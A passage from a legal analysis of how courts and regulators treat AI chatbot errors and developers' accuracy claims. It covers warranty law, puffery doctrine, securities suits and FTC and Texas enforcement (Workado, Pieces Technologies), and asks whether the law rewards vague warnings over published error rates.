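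Older cases about computers reached the opposite result. Sookman cites a 1972 American decision that held an insurer to a policy renewal issued by its computer. But that computer was following the insurer's instructions, whereas nobody at the Chinese company had instructed the app to offer anyone money.

The court declined to apply strict product liability. It then asked whether the company had been at fault, and set out three duties for providers. A provider must screen strictly for illegal content. It must tell users prominently that output may be inaccurate. It must also use the industry's normal methods for improving accuracy, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and uses them to write its answer.

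The company had put notices about the app's limits on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and it had used retrieval. The court found the company not at fault. It also found that the user had proved no loss and that the false information had not materially affected any decision about where to apply. The claim would therefore have failed even without the warnings, as Walters's claim would have in Georgia.

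Even so, this is the clearest support so far for the view that the law rewards general warnings. In Georgia the warnings were some of the evidence that OpenAI had been careful, whereas in Hangzhou warning users was itself a legal duty, and prominent notices that content might be inaccurate were enough to meet it. Liang concludes that providers should keep version-controlled records of their on-screen warnings in case of litigation. In a note published with the newspaper's account, a division head of the court added that the public should treat generative AI as an aid to writing and searching, and check what it produces.

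The duty to warn was more specific for some questions, however. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers report that when a question involves personal safety or property, a provider must also give a conspicuous warning at the appropriate time and place. Services in specialised fields such as healthcare must meet higher technical standards. The nurse's dose chatbot would fall under both rules, so its developer would probably need to show a warning with the answer about the dose, not just a permanent line under the text box. But the published accounts don't describe any requirement to include the 32% error rate for children in that warning.

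One of the court's reasons for rejecting strict liability may discourage developers from publishing error rates. The court held that the app was a service, not a product, partly because the app had no specific, fixed use and no workable standard for inspecting its quality. A developer that publishes an error rate for dose questions has named a specific use and described a way to inspect quality, so it would have more trouble relying on that reasoning than a developer that offered a general assistant and warned that its answers might be wrong.

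*Moffatt* and the Hangzhou case probably had different results as much because of the questions users asked as because of the warnings. Air Canada wrote its own refund rules and could have checked the chatbot's answer against them. The Chinese developer's system answered questions about every university and many other subjects, and the court thought it technically unrealistic to expect the developer to review each answer.

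### Whether customers already expect errors

Aesthetify, a German clinic run by two doctors who appear in public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, argued that it needed no warning because everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. On 3 April 2025, its website chatbot described the two as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, and then in aesthetic treatments. It ended each answer by offering an appointment. Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and the second and third titles do not exist.

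A consumer association sued under Germany's law against misleading commercial practices, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the clinic on 12 May 2026 (case I-4 UKl 3/25, published online by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW). The court rejected the argument about what customers know because the clinic had not shown that consumers treat chatbot answers as unreliable until they have checked them, and it held that this is not a matter of general experience. It reasoned that many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes than humans. It added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot to talk to customers if they distrusted its answers.

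The Munich judges used much the same argument against Google two weeks later. It is a good argument against a company that relies on public scepticism while profiting from public trust. It doesn't rule out a defence based on a warning that customers actually saw, because the clinic's case, as the judgment records it, was about what customers already knew. The court in the clinic's case ordered it to stop making the claims and to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter. It allowed an appeal, and the judgment was not yet final when Eckert (2026) described it in *Liability for AI*.

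A more specific notice might not have helped the clinic either. The judges thought that prospective patients would obviously ask about specialist qualifications, and that the clinic could easily have prevented the false answers before launch. It did so after the complaint by adding an instruction to the model and a filter for the German word for a specialist doctor. When a company can remove a particular error that easily, disclosing the error seems like a poor substitute for fixing it.

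DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes *Moffatt* and the Hamm judgment as a sign that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable for what chatbots on their websites tell customers. Strict liability would go further than *Moffatt*, in which Rivers found negligence after the airline offered no evidence of care. The firm knew of no similar American decision as of June 2026. A California law, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence of comparative fault, the share of blame that belongs to someone else, so a company could argue that a customer ignored its warning.

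Courts may also refuse to enforce a disclaimer they consider unfair. An opinion piece in Singapore Law Watch predicts that courts will not enforce the standard term "We are not responsible for AI errors", because a business that lets a chatbot make unverified statements to consumers is arguably negligent itself.

### Error rates and warnings as contract terms

In all these cases the claimant sued over the chatbot's answer. A customer can also sue over the reliability statement, arguing that the company promised a certain level of accuracy and delivered less. The wording of the statement matters most in this kind of claim.

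In the United States, Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that almost every state has adopted, governs sales of goods. Under section 2-313 a seller gives an express warranty by making an "affirmation of fact or promise" about the goods that becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller does not have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. (General praise, or puffery, does not count.)

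The code also adds implied warranties, which apply even if the seller makes no claims. Goods from a merchant must be fit for their ordinary purpose. If the seller knows that the buyer has a particular purpose and is relying on the seller's judgment, the goods must be fit for that purpose too.

Section 2-316 lets a seller exclude these implied warranties with conspicuous wording, or with a phrase such as "as is". An express warranty is much harder to exclude. A court will read the warranty and the disclaimer as consistent if it reasonably can. If it can't, the disclaimer has no effect. For example, a seller who states that a car has a new engine cannot disclaim that statement in the small print.

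Suppose the hospital buys the dose chatbot and the code applies. If the developer has said only that the chatbot "can make mistakes", it has affirmed nothing that could prove false. The hospital could still argue that a dose chatbot that gets a third of children's doses wrong is not fit for its ordinary purpose. A conspicuous exclusion of implied warranties would defeat that argument and leave the hospital with no warranty claim.

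"98% accurate" is the riskiest of the three descriptions for the developer. A court would probably treat it as an affirmation of fact, and the developer's own test found that 92% of the answers were right. The court probably wouldn't enforce a clause elsewhere in the contract that excluded all warranties, because the clause would contradict the 98% figure.

The statement "Wrong on 8% of 1,000 dose questions, mostly for children" is harder to classify. The developer would call it a report of a test, which is true if the test took place as described. The hospital might read it as a promise that about 8% of the answers would be wrong on its own wards. Only a fifth of the test questions were about children. If half of the hospital's are, the chatbot will be wrong 17% of the time even though it performs exactly as it did in the test, and the hospital will have some basis for a claim.

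The developer can reduce this risk by disclosing more. Separate rates of 2% for adults and 32% for children would remain correct whatever mix of questions the hospital asked. The developer could add that these were results on a stated set of questions and not a guarantee of future performance, which a court could easily read as consistent with the figures. An unqualified headline figure therefore creates the most risk under contract law, and it is also the least useful figure to the nurse.

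Publishing the detailed rates is still riskier than publishing none, because they can be wrong or go out of date. If the developer ran the test carelessly, the hospital could also sue for negligent misrepresentation, since a buyer would reasonably rely on a detailed result.

Developers can limit that extra risk by contract, which weakens the case for withholding reliability figures. A clause stating that the written contract is the whole agreement may keep an error rate in an earlier brochure or system card from becoming a term. The code also lets a seller limit what the buyer can recover, for instance to a refund, unless the limit is unconscionable. Courts presume that a limit is unconscionable when it applies to injuries caused by consumer goods. A developer selling to a hospital could therefore publish its figures and cap its liability for them. OpenAI's terms for individuals already include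 a liability cap.

All of this assumes that a chatbot counts as goods, which the code defines broadly as movable things. American courts have often applied Article 2 to packaged software. But a hospital that pays for access to a model on the developer's servers receives no copy of the software, so the arrangement looks more like a service, and courts have not settled how to treat it. If Article 2 does not apply, ordinary contract law does. A service provider normally promises reasonable care rather than a particular result, so there may be no implied warranty of fitness for the developer to exclude. Under either body of law, a definite figure written into the contract binds the developer.

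### Contracts between developers and deployers

The business that deals with the customer usually did not build the model. Aesthetify said that an outside consultancy had developed, configured and trained its chatbot. The Hamm court held the clinic responsible for its contractor, whatever the contractor had done. A deployer in that position pays first and then checks what its supplier promised.

Both Cassels and Thompson advise businesses to state in the contract who is responsible for a chatbot's errors. That advice gives deployers a reason to want the information that developers have a reason to withhold. A hospital that expects to pay for wrong doses should ask for the two error rates, a description of the test, and compensation if the chatbot does worse. A developer that promises no accuracy in its standard terms will resist, and the outcome depends largely on how much the hospital is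 spending.

A large hospital group might obtain the figures in a negotiated contract, while a small clinic that accepts standard terms gets a disclaimer. These contracts are seldom public, so outsiders cannot tell how often developers give error rates to their bigger customers. A private promise also might not help the nurse, because the hospital's contract could guarantee a 32% error rate while the screen shows only that the system "can make mistakes".

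## Sales and investor claims: why figures can be sued on and generalities often cannot

A developer's advertisements and investor presentations reach people who have not negotiated with it. Customers who overpaid because of a false advertisement can sue under consumer protection law, and investors can sue under securities law. In both kinds of case, the developer usually argues first that its words were too vague to mislead anyone.

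### The puffery test

Judges dismiss a claim if the statement behind it is puffery, meaning praise so general that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. They look for a specific, measurable statement that evidence could prove false. In *Dolly v. GitLab Inc.* (2025), the Northern District of California contrasted vague corporate optimism with statements "capable of objective verification". Nobody can sue the maker of the dose chatbot for advertising "a smarter way to check doses", but if it advertises "wrong on 2% of adult dose questions", a hospital can test the chatbot and sue if the error rate is much higher.

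One reason for the rule is that buyers expect sellers to praise their goods, so they make allowance for it. Securities law similarly requires that a false statement be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have thought it important. *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud* (Polek, 2026) gives the example of Align, a maker of dental aligners that called China a "great growth market". A US appeals court treated this as ordinary optimism. The other, practical reason is that no evidence could settle whether a market is "great", and if courts tried to decide such questions, almost any disappointed buyer could sue over a slogan.

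These reasons can point in different directions. A claim about safety may be impossible to measure and still persuade a parent to buy.

### Two child car seats

Sarah ElSayed sued Columbus Trading Partners over an infant car seat called the Aton G. The company had advertised a "higher standard of safety" because the seat was engineered in Germany. It then recalled the seats because a pin anchoring the harness tended to break. When ElSayed sued, repair kits were not yet available, and the company was telling parents to check the pins before every journey.

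On 17 April 2026, Judge Frederic Block dismissed *ElSayed v. Columbus Trading Partners*. He agreed with ElSayed that a car seat that needs checking before every use is defective. But her false advertising claims failed because the company's statements were too vague. Bloomberg Law's *Infant Car Seat Maker Defeats Proposed Safety Defect Class Suit* (2026) quotes the judge's view that a "single superlative safety claim" was not enough.

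Block distinguished between claiming to sell the safest product and claiming to set the highest safety standards, because he thought a standard describes a policy or plan, not how the product turns out. In her summary of the case, *“higher standard of safety” is puffery even as to child car seats*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet mocked the idea of requiring consumers to read like lawyers. Block also acknowledged that courts had disagreed about similar boasts by the taxi company Uber, including "the safest rides on the road". Some judges thought a comparison with other rides could be verified, while others found the phrase too boastful or vague.

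Less than three weeks earlier, a judge in a neighbouring federal court had let a similar case go ahead. Nuna had recalled more than 600,000 of its Rava car seats because crumbs and dust could loosen the harness. Judge Castel (2026), in *Ricardo Moncada v. Nuna Baby Essentials, Inc.*, held that "premium" and "unwavering security" were puffery. But Nuna had also advertised that the seat "exceeds American safety standards" and that independent laboratories regularly tested its products. Nuna objected that it had not named a specific standard, but Castel answered that a reasonable buyer could still take these as verifiable claims about the law and about Nuna's testing.

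Nuna has not lost, because Castel decided only that the claim was plausible enough to continue. But Nuna referred to outside standards and tests, which told buyers slightly more than Columbus did, and it has to defend a lawsuit that Columbus escaped. The same would probably happen if one chatbot maker advertised "a higher standard of accuracy" and another advertised "more accurate than hospital rules require, as independent tests confirm". Neither statement contains a figure, so a developer can't avoid liability just by leaving out numbers.

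### Claims about AI

Lawsuits over AI claims are becoming more common. In *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026) count seven AI-related securities cases in 2023 and 15 in 2024. Polek counts about 16 AI-related class actions in 2025, or 8% of all federal securities class actions that year.

GitLab, which sells a software development platform, was one of the companies sued. Its AI features include Code Suggestions, which proposes code. In March 2024 GitLab issued a disappointing forecast, and its share price fell by about 21%. Investors alleged that its executives had exaggerated what the AI could do and how much customers wanted it.

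The court dismissed the case on 14 August 2025. Many of the statements were forecasts, which a federal statute protects if the company adds meaningful cautions. Others were puffery, such as "We feel good about our ability to compete". Pao and colleagues, lawyers at Cooley, conclude that phrases like "we believe" are an effective defensive tool.

Two of GitLab's claims were more definite. The company said it already had 14 AI features available, and that customers had reported efficiency improvements "upwards of 50%" with Code Suggestions. The court described these as specific facts about the past or present, but the investors lost on them because they had no evidence that either was false. One former employee said the AI products were "not there yet", but did not identify a missing feature or explain how any feature fell short.

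This reason is easy to miss in summaries of the case. Barnes & Thornburg's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* (2025), for example, lists the claim about 14 features among statements that were either forecasts or puffery, before it turns to the lack of evidence. The difference matters to a developer thinking about publishing an error rate. GitLab's figures were open to challenge, and GitLab won because nobody showed that they were wrong. The court let the investors amend their complaint, but by January 2026 they had agreed to drop their claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *GitLab Shareholder Drops Suit Against Executives Over AI Demand* (2026).

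Pao and colleagues find a stronger warning against precision in a case about Cruise, the self-driving car company that General Motors (GM) controlled. Executives had told investors that Cruise's cars were "fully driverless" and had reached "Level 4", a grade on a scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and allegedly dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later recalled its whole fleet, and investors sued.

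On 28 March 2025 Judge Shalina Kumar dismissed the claims over "fully driverless" but let some of the claims over "Level 4" continue. Pao and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies, argue that the two phrases meant essentially the same thing, and that claims over the technical one survived because judges lack the expertise to assess it at such an early stage. They predict that companies may turn to "broader, less precise descriptions", which they call unfortunate. Their prediction is close to the hypothesis that the law rewards vagueness.

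Kumar's opinion, which FindLaw publishes as *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, does not fit their explanation very well. She held that investors would have understood "fully driverless" to mean that the car had no safety driver, which was true. She did not hold that the phrase was puffery. GM's executives had explained the phrase that way, and Cruise had published a safety report that discussed the remote staff who helped its cars.

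"Level 4" had a stricter meaning, requiring a system to do all of the driving in the conditions it is meant for and to bring the car to a safe stop if something goes wrong. The cars did not meet that standard if, as the investors alleged, remote staff directed them 2–4% of the time and they often stalled in traffic and blocked emergency vehicles.

A claim in plain language could also get this far. Cruise's former chief executive Daniel Ammann had said that the cars operated with "the human out of the loop". Alston & Bird (2025) note that Kumar thought a reasonable investor could take this to mean that the cars needed no human input at all. Both "Level 4" and Ammann's phrase had a meaning that the evidence could contradict.

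The investors also challenged the claim that Cruise's cars were "safer than a human driver", but this challenge failed because they offered no facts about how safely humans drive. They had calculated that, at Cruise's crash rate, the driving public would hit children more than 27 times a day, but they did not say how often human drivers actually do. Disproving such a comparison requires evidence about both sides. If Cruise had stated a crash rate instead, investors would have needed evidence only about Cruise.

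The investors had less success against GM itself. Its officers had also said "Level 4", but nothing in the complaint suggested that they knew or should have known this was false. A ruling in February 2026 ended the last claims against GM and its officers, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026) by Paul, Weiss, which represented GM. The ruling depended on who had made certain statements, not on how precise they were.

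A case about Tesla's driver-assistance technology also complicates the advice to be vague. On 2 December 2025 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of investors' legal claims about its safety. Pao and colleagues report that the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, had claimed only that people could drive more safely with the technology's help, not that it was safer than a human driver, and that it still required "a fully attentive driver". This distinction decided the point, so the narrower claim was legally safer here. But Tesla's general warnings also helped. It had told investors that the technology was highly complex and constantly changing, which the court thought made it harder to infer fraud from missed deadlines.

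### An AI product that did not exist

In the spring of 2026 an investor, Kevin Kulak, won a lawsuit in Delaware without going to trial. The siblings Itshak and Keren-Or On had founded Movado PT Technologies to make a physiotherapy app. In a June 2020 presentation, they told investors that the app offered a "fully autonomous exercise coach" and was "visually monitoring the user" to check posture and count repetitions. Kulak lent the company $250,000 that autumn and never got it back.

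Keren-Or On later admitted under oath that Movado had no working product at the time, and described its autonomous platform as a "vision". In *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak (“Itzik”) On, et al.*, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick (2026) ruled on 24 April that the Ons had fraudulently induced the loan. They had argued that Kulak was relying on speculation, hindsight and forward-looking statements. McCormick replied that the presentation described the app in the present tense and did not call the technology a work in progress.

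Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes the decision as a signal that Delaware courts will not treat exaggerated AI claims as puffery in every corporate context. That seems right, but the case was unusually easy. The Ons no longer had a lawyer, and Itshak On refused 18 times to answer questions about whether the technology in the presentation worked. Their defence also concerned forecasts rather than puffery. A developer whose chatbot works most of the time would have much more to argue in its defence.

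A Delaware decision from the previous month is closer to the puffery question, though it does not concern AI. The court refused to dismiss fraud claims over a company's oral statements about its plans for after a business deal. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, in *Chancery Holds Specific Oral Statements About Post-Closing Plans May Exceed Mere Puffery*, read the decision to mean that even spoken promises can go beyond puffery if they are specific.

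| Statement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuna: "exceeds American safety standards" | Case continued | A buyer could read it as a verifiable fact |
| Cruise: "Level 4" | Case continued against Cruise and two of its executives | Alleged facts contradicted a published standard |
| Movado: "fully autonomous exercise coach" | Investor won | There was no working product |
| Columbus: "higher standard of safety" | Dismissed | Too vague |
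| GitLab: "We feel good about our ability to compete" | Dismissed | Puffery |
| GitLab: 14 AI features available | Dismissed | No evidence that it was false |
| Cruise: "fully driverless" | Dismissed | True as investors would have understood it |
| Cruise: "safer than a human driver" | Dismissed | No facts about human drivers |
| Tesla: people drive more safely with the system's help | Dismissed | Narrower than the claim investors attacked |

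Vagueness explains only two of the six dismissals. In the other four, the claim was definite enough to test, but the plaintiffs could not show that the company had said anything false.

### Whether puffery doctrine discourages precision

The argument that puffery doctrine encourages vagueness is simple. The developer of the dose chatbot can call it "highly reliable" on a sales page without much risk, whether it gets 2% of answers wrong or 32%. If the developer publishes a figure, it may have to pay compensation if the figure is wrong, and legal fees if someone merely claims it is. GitLab's figures did not lead to liability, but the company still had to spend months getting the case dismissed. Puffery doctrine therefore exposes companies that make precise claims to legal costs that a vaguer competitor largely avoids.

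A true figure is not actionable, and a developer can reduce its risk further by advertising a looser figure than the one it measured. If it measures an error rate of 2% and advertises "under 5%", a later result of 3% would not make the advertisement false, and no buyer has reason to sue because a chatbot turned out better than promised. But "under 5%" sells fewer chatbots than "2%".

Honest mistakes are also less risky in statements to investors than in statements to consumers. Securities fraud requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, which is why GM's officers escaped. Under the New York consumer law that Castel applied, a buyer has to prove that the company's conduct was aimed at consumers, was misleading in a way that mattered, and caused an injury, but does not have to prove intent. A developer that carefully measures an error rate and gets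 it wrong could therefore have a good defence against its shareholders but a poor one against its customers.

A second reply is that buyers discount empty praise, so a figure is worth more to an honest seller. The legal risk of stating a figure may even be what makes it valuable, because a company with a bad chatbot takes a serious risk if it copies "2%" but not if it copies "highly reliable". Polek cites a 2025 study in which companies that made their first substantive AI disclosures in annual filings saw unusually high share returns, which suggests that investors reward details they find credible.

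I doubt that this settles the matter, and Polek's own evidence is mixed.

She also notes that statements about AI features can change investors' expectations even when they are general. Ordinary users are probably worse than investors at discounting praise, because they have less time and no analysts to help them. If no rival advertises an error rate, a buyer has little reason to distrust a developer that doesn't advertise one.

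### Half-truths and silence

Vague or partial statements can still be grounds for a lawsuit if they mislead by leaving something out. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 forbids a company to omit a material fact if the omission makes its statements misleading. The dose chatbot's "98% accurate" would be such a half-truth, because it leaves out the children's doses.

A warning can also be a half-truth. GitLab's investors argued that the company's warnings presented risks as hypothetical when those risks had already become real. The court rejected the argument because the investors had not backed it with detailed facts, but it contrasted their case with an earlier one in which the company allegedly already knew the bad news. A developer that tells investors its dose chatbot "may" struggle with some patients, when it already has the test results for children, would be in a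 weaker position than GitLab. The warning that a chatbot "can make mistakes" is harder to attack because it implies that mistakes happen.

The rule on half-truths has a limited effect on vagueness because it applies only if the company has made a statement that the missing fact would correct. Praise that is too vague to be false is usually also too vague to be misleading by omission. The developers most exposed to the rule are those that publish their good figures and withhold the bad ones, and they can avoid that risk by publishing both or neither.

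New York consumer law goes further and can make a business liable for not disclosing important information that only it has. Buyers of Nuna's car seats lost on this argument because, as Tushnet explains in *safety claims aren’t vague in context of child car seats* (2026), they relied on complaints about loose harnesses that anyone could read on Reddit or in a government database. A developer's unpublished test of children's doses is different, since nobody outside the company can look it up. Publishing the result, even in a system card, would give the developer a much better defense against such a claim.

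Cruise benefited similarly from having published an account of its remote staff. The account was informative, though not an error rate, and it protected Cruise more directly than general warnings protected OpenAI in Georgia.

### Keeping a figure true

A developer that wants to defend its error rate as true has to keep it true, which is harder for a chatbot than for a car seat. The car seat in the shop is the one the laboratory tested, or a close copy. But a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight and leave the old figure on the sales page. To be sure the figure still holds, the developer would have to put all 1,000 dose questions to the new model and have someone qualified mark the answers.

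Users also ask questions that the test did not include. A nurse might ask about a drug approved after the test, or about a patient with kidney failure who takes three other medicines. The developer may have measured the 2% rate accurately and still not know how often the chatbot gets those questions wrong.

A test gives only an estimate, even if neither the model nor the questions change. If the developer's questions were a random sample of what nurses ask, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 1.2% and 3.2% for adults, and between about 26% and 39% for children. A hospital that measures 3% for adults has not shown that the developer's 2% figure was dishonest or careless, though its lawyers may argue that it was.

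As in a contract, the developer can remove much of this risk by reporting a test result instead of a general claim. "Our chatbot is wrong on 2% of adult dose questions" describes whatever model the hospital is using today, and McCormick's attention to the present tense in Movado's presentation suggests that a court would read it that way. "In March, version 4 gave wrong answers to 16 of 800 adult dose questions" remains true even if the developer later changes the model. It is also more useful to a hospital, which can check whether it still has version 4.

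A dated figure can still become misleading. If the developer learns that version 5 is worse and keeps advertising the result for version 4, a customer could reasonably call that a half-truth. Someone at the company would have to remember to take the figure down or add the new one, which a phrase like "highly reliable" does not require.

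## Consumer protection enforcement against accuracy claims

The investors who sued GitLab lost partly because they could not show that its figures were false. The FTC does not always have to show that an accuracy figure is false, because it can ask what evidence the developer had when it published the figure. A developer that had none has broken the law even if the figure later turns out to be right.

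### Deception and substantiation

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. It judges the overall impression an advertisement gives, so a company can be liable for a claim it only implied.

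The FTC also requires substantiation, which means an advertiser must have evidence for a factual claim when it makes the claim. The amount of evidence needed depends partly on the product and on the harm a false claim could do, so a claim about drug doses needs more than a claim about film recommendations. An advertiser that mentions tests must have those tests. FTC orders often call for "competent and reliable evidence", which usually means tests or studies that qualified people conduct objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The company can run the tests itself.

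These rules require a developer to have a sound test behind a figure such as "98% accurate" but almost no evidence for a general warning such as "can make mistakes". "Highly accurate" is harder to classify. A court might dismiss it as puffery, but a regulator may treat it as a factual claim if the rest of the advertisement leads buyers to read it as one.

### Workado's 98%

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that classifies text as human-written or AI-generated. Until June 2024, its website advertised 98% accuracy, or 98.3% in places, on text from "ChatGPT, GPT4, Claude, & Bard". The company offered a free version and, for about a year, a subscription at $49 a month.

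According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the model in Workado's detector came from two students in Norway, who built it for a bachelor's thesis and posted it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, but Workado told customers that its detector had been trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

The advertised figure was about right for research abstracts. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, in which the students Sivesind and Winje describe their models, reports 98.2% accuracy on them. But Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and published the results. Its best accuracy there was 74.5%, and it identified only 53.2% of the AI-generated texts. Workado ran no tests of its own and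 advertised the result for abstracts.

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it contrasted the advertised 98% with a 53% "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", and an official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". This contrast exaggerates the gap because the 98% is the share of all texts that the model sorted correctly, whereas the 53% covers only AI-generated texts. The comparable figure for non-academic texts is 74.5%. If the 53% and 74.5% came from one test in which half the texts were AI-generated, the model sorted about 96% of the human-written texts correctly.

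Different users would need different figures from that test. A teacher worried about accusing an honest student would care most about the 96%. A marketer checking whether AI-generated copy will pass as human would need the 53%, because the detector would wrongly classify almost half of such copy as human-written. The press release doesn't separate these measures as the complaint does.

The FTC brought a single charge, that the 98% claim was false or misleading, or lacked substantiation when Workado made it, any of which would have been enough. Workado could have avoided the charge by advertising "98% on research abstracts, about 75% on other text". The students had already done the testing, though Workado would still have needed evidence for text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4. Few people would pay $49 a month for a detector described that way, so Workado probably left out the worse result for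 commercial rather than legal reasons.

### What the Workado order requires

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 allows Workado to make claims, express or implied, about how well its products detect AI content only if the claims are not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for them. Workado needs that evidence each time it repeats a claim, so a test of an old model will not support an advertisement indefinitely. The order ordinarily lasts 20 years.

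Workado must also keep the data and documents behind any evidence it relies on, including records of how it kept test texts separate from training texts and why it thought the test data suited the expected uses. A company under this requirement in 2023 would have had to explain why research abstracts were a good test for marketing copy.

The order does not require Workado to pay anything, and Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. However, each violation of the order can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088.

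Workado also had to email its subscribers a notice worded by the FTC, which says that the FTC found no proof for the 98% claim and that Workado has stopped making it. The notice does not mention 74.5% or 53.2%. It closes with the hope that customers will use the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing". The FTC therefore had Workado send customers a general statement in place of a misleading figure, although more informative figures were already public.

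Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to also require Workado to submit its detector to independent testing. The second group also wanted Workado to publish the detector's effectiveness on its website. The FTC declined, replying that the order already addressed the conduct in the complaint because Workado would need evidence whenever it made a claim. The FTC announced that the commissioners had approved the order 3–0.

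At one point the FTC seems to have planned to require more disclosure. Its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a requirement that Workado post a statement of its supporting evidence on its web pages within a day of making a claim. The final order refers to such a provision but does not contain one, and neither does the April draft of the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025). Even with that provision, Workado would have had nothing to post if it made no claims.

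### Pieces Technologies and its "severe hallucination rate"

A year earlier, the attorney general of Texas had objected to a much more ambitious figure from Pieces Technologies. The Dallas company sells hospitals an AI system that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, and at least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time.

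The Texas Attorney General (2024) said in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about accuracy and safety. The announcement gives no corrected rate, so the case is harder to judge than Workado's, in which anyone can compare the advertisement with the students' results.

A doctor could learn little from even a correct rate of this kind without knowing which errors count as "severe." The term might cover any error that could change a patient's treatment, or only those that could kill. The doctor would also need to know whether the company counted errors per summary or per fact. If each summary contains 20 facts, the rate per summary could be up to 20 times the rate per fact. The metrics' names are also confusing, because Healthcare Dive reported a "critical" rate below 0.001% and a "severe" rate below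 1 in 100,000, which are the same number.

Such a low rate is also difficult to substantiate. Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000.

*Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the settlement, which deals mainly with definitions and methods. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric or benchmark for its AI's output, it must clearly and conspicuously explain what the metric means and how the company calculated it. Alternatively, it may hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. An audit could give hospitals more confidence in a figure without helping them understand it.

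Other terms apply whether or not Pieces advertises a metric. Pieces must disclose known or reasonably knowable limitations of its products, including risks to patients from inaccurate output, and misuses that make errors or harm more likely. It must also document the types of data and models it used and explain what each product is for. The attorney general said the aim was to make sure hospital staff understand how far they should rely on the product.

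Pieces denied wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, that the rate was the settlement's "sole focus", and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. Pieces also said it paid no financial settlement, and pointed out that the state could end the agreement after one year if the company asked.

No court decided who was right about the rate, because Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's section on *Voluntary Compliance*, such an assurance does not count as an admission. If the company later breaks its terms, however, the breach is prima facie evidence of a violation, which is enough to prove one unless the company rebuts it.

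### Enforcement in late 2025 and 2026

The FTC has continued to bring cases over AI claims, though mostly easier ones. Duarte (2026), in the law firm newsletter *ICYMI*, describes the FTC's settlement with Growth Cave, which sold software for running online courses. The company claimed its AI would automate nearly 100% of the work, but according to the FTC, customers still had to upload advertisements, set appointments and enter messages themselves. The proposed order bars misleading claims about AI performance even if the product does use AI.

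In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay a total of $930,000. The FTC alleged that they had falsely claimed to offer an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". Like the investor's case against Movado, these disputes concern products that allegedly could not do what the seller described. They give little indication of how the FTC would treat a developer that tested its system carefully but published a slightly wrong accuracy figure.

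Bracewell and Syed (2026) report in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* that the Texas attorney general is increasingly using the state's deceptive practices law against technology companies and has announced investigations into AI companies. An investigation can be expensive even if it never leads to a finding.

In December 2024, an FTC order banned Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, from offering a service that could generate customer reviews. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to review past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC cancelled the Rytr order on 22 December 2025. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under that instruction. The FTC announced that the vote was 2–0.

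Accuracy claims still carry legal risk after the cancellation. The original complaint was about what customers might do with Rytr's tool, and did not accuse the company of exaggerating the tool's performance. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners reasoned that the tool had legitimate uses and that the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review. They added that the agency would continue to pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cited its January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer".

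This makes a company's own statements more important. If the FTC is reluctant to act over what a tool might generate but willing to act over advertising claims, a developer can lower its risk by making fewer claims about the tool.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy", which concerns changes to model outputs rather than error rates. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports the FTC's warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's output to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) explains that the risk arises if a company does not clearly disclose the changes.

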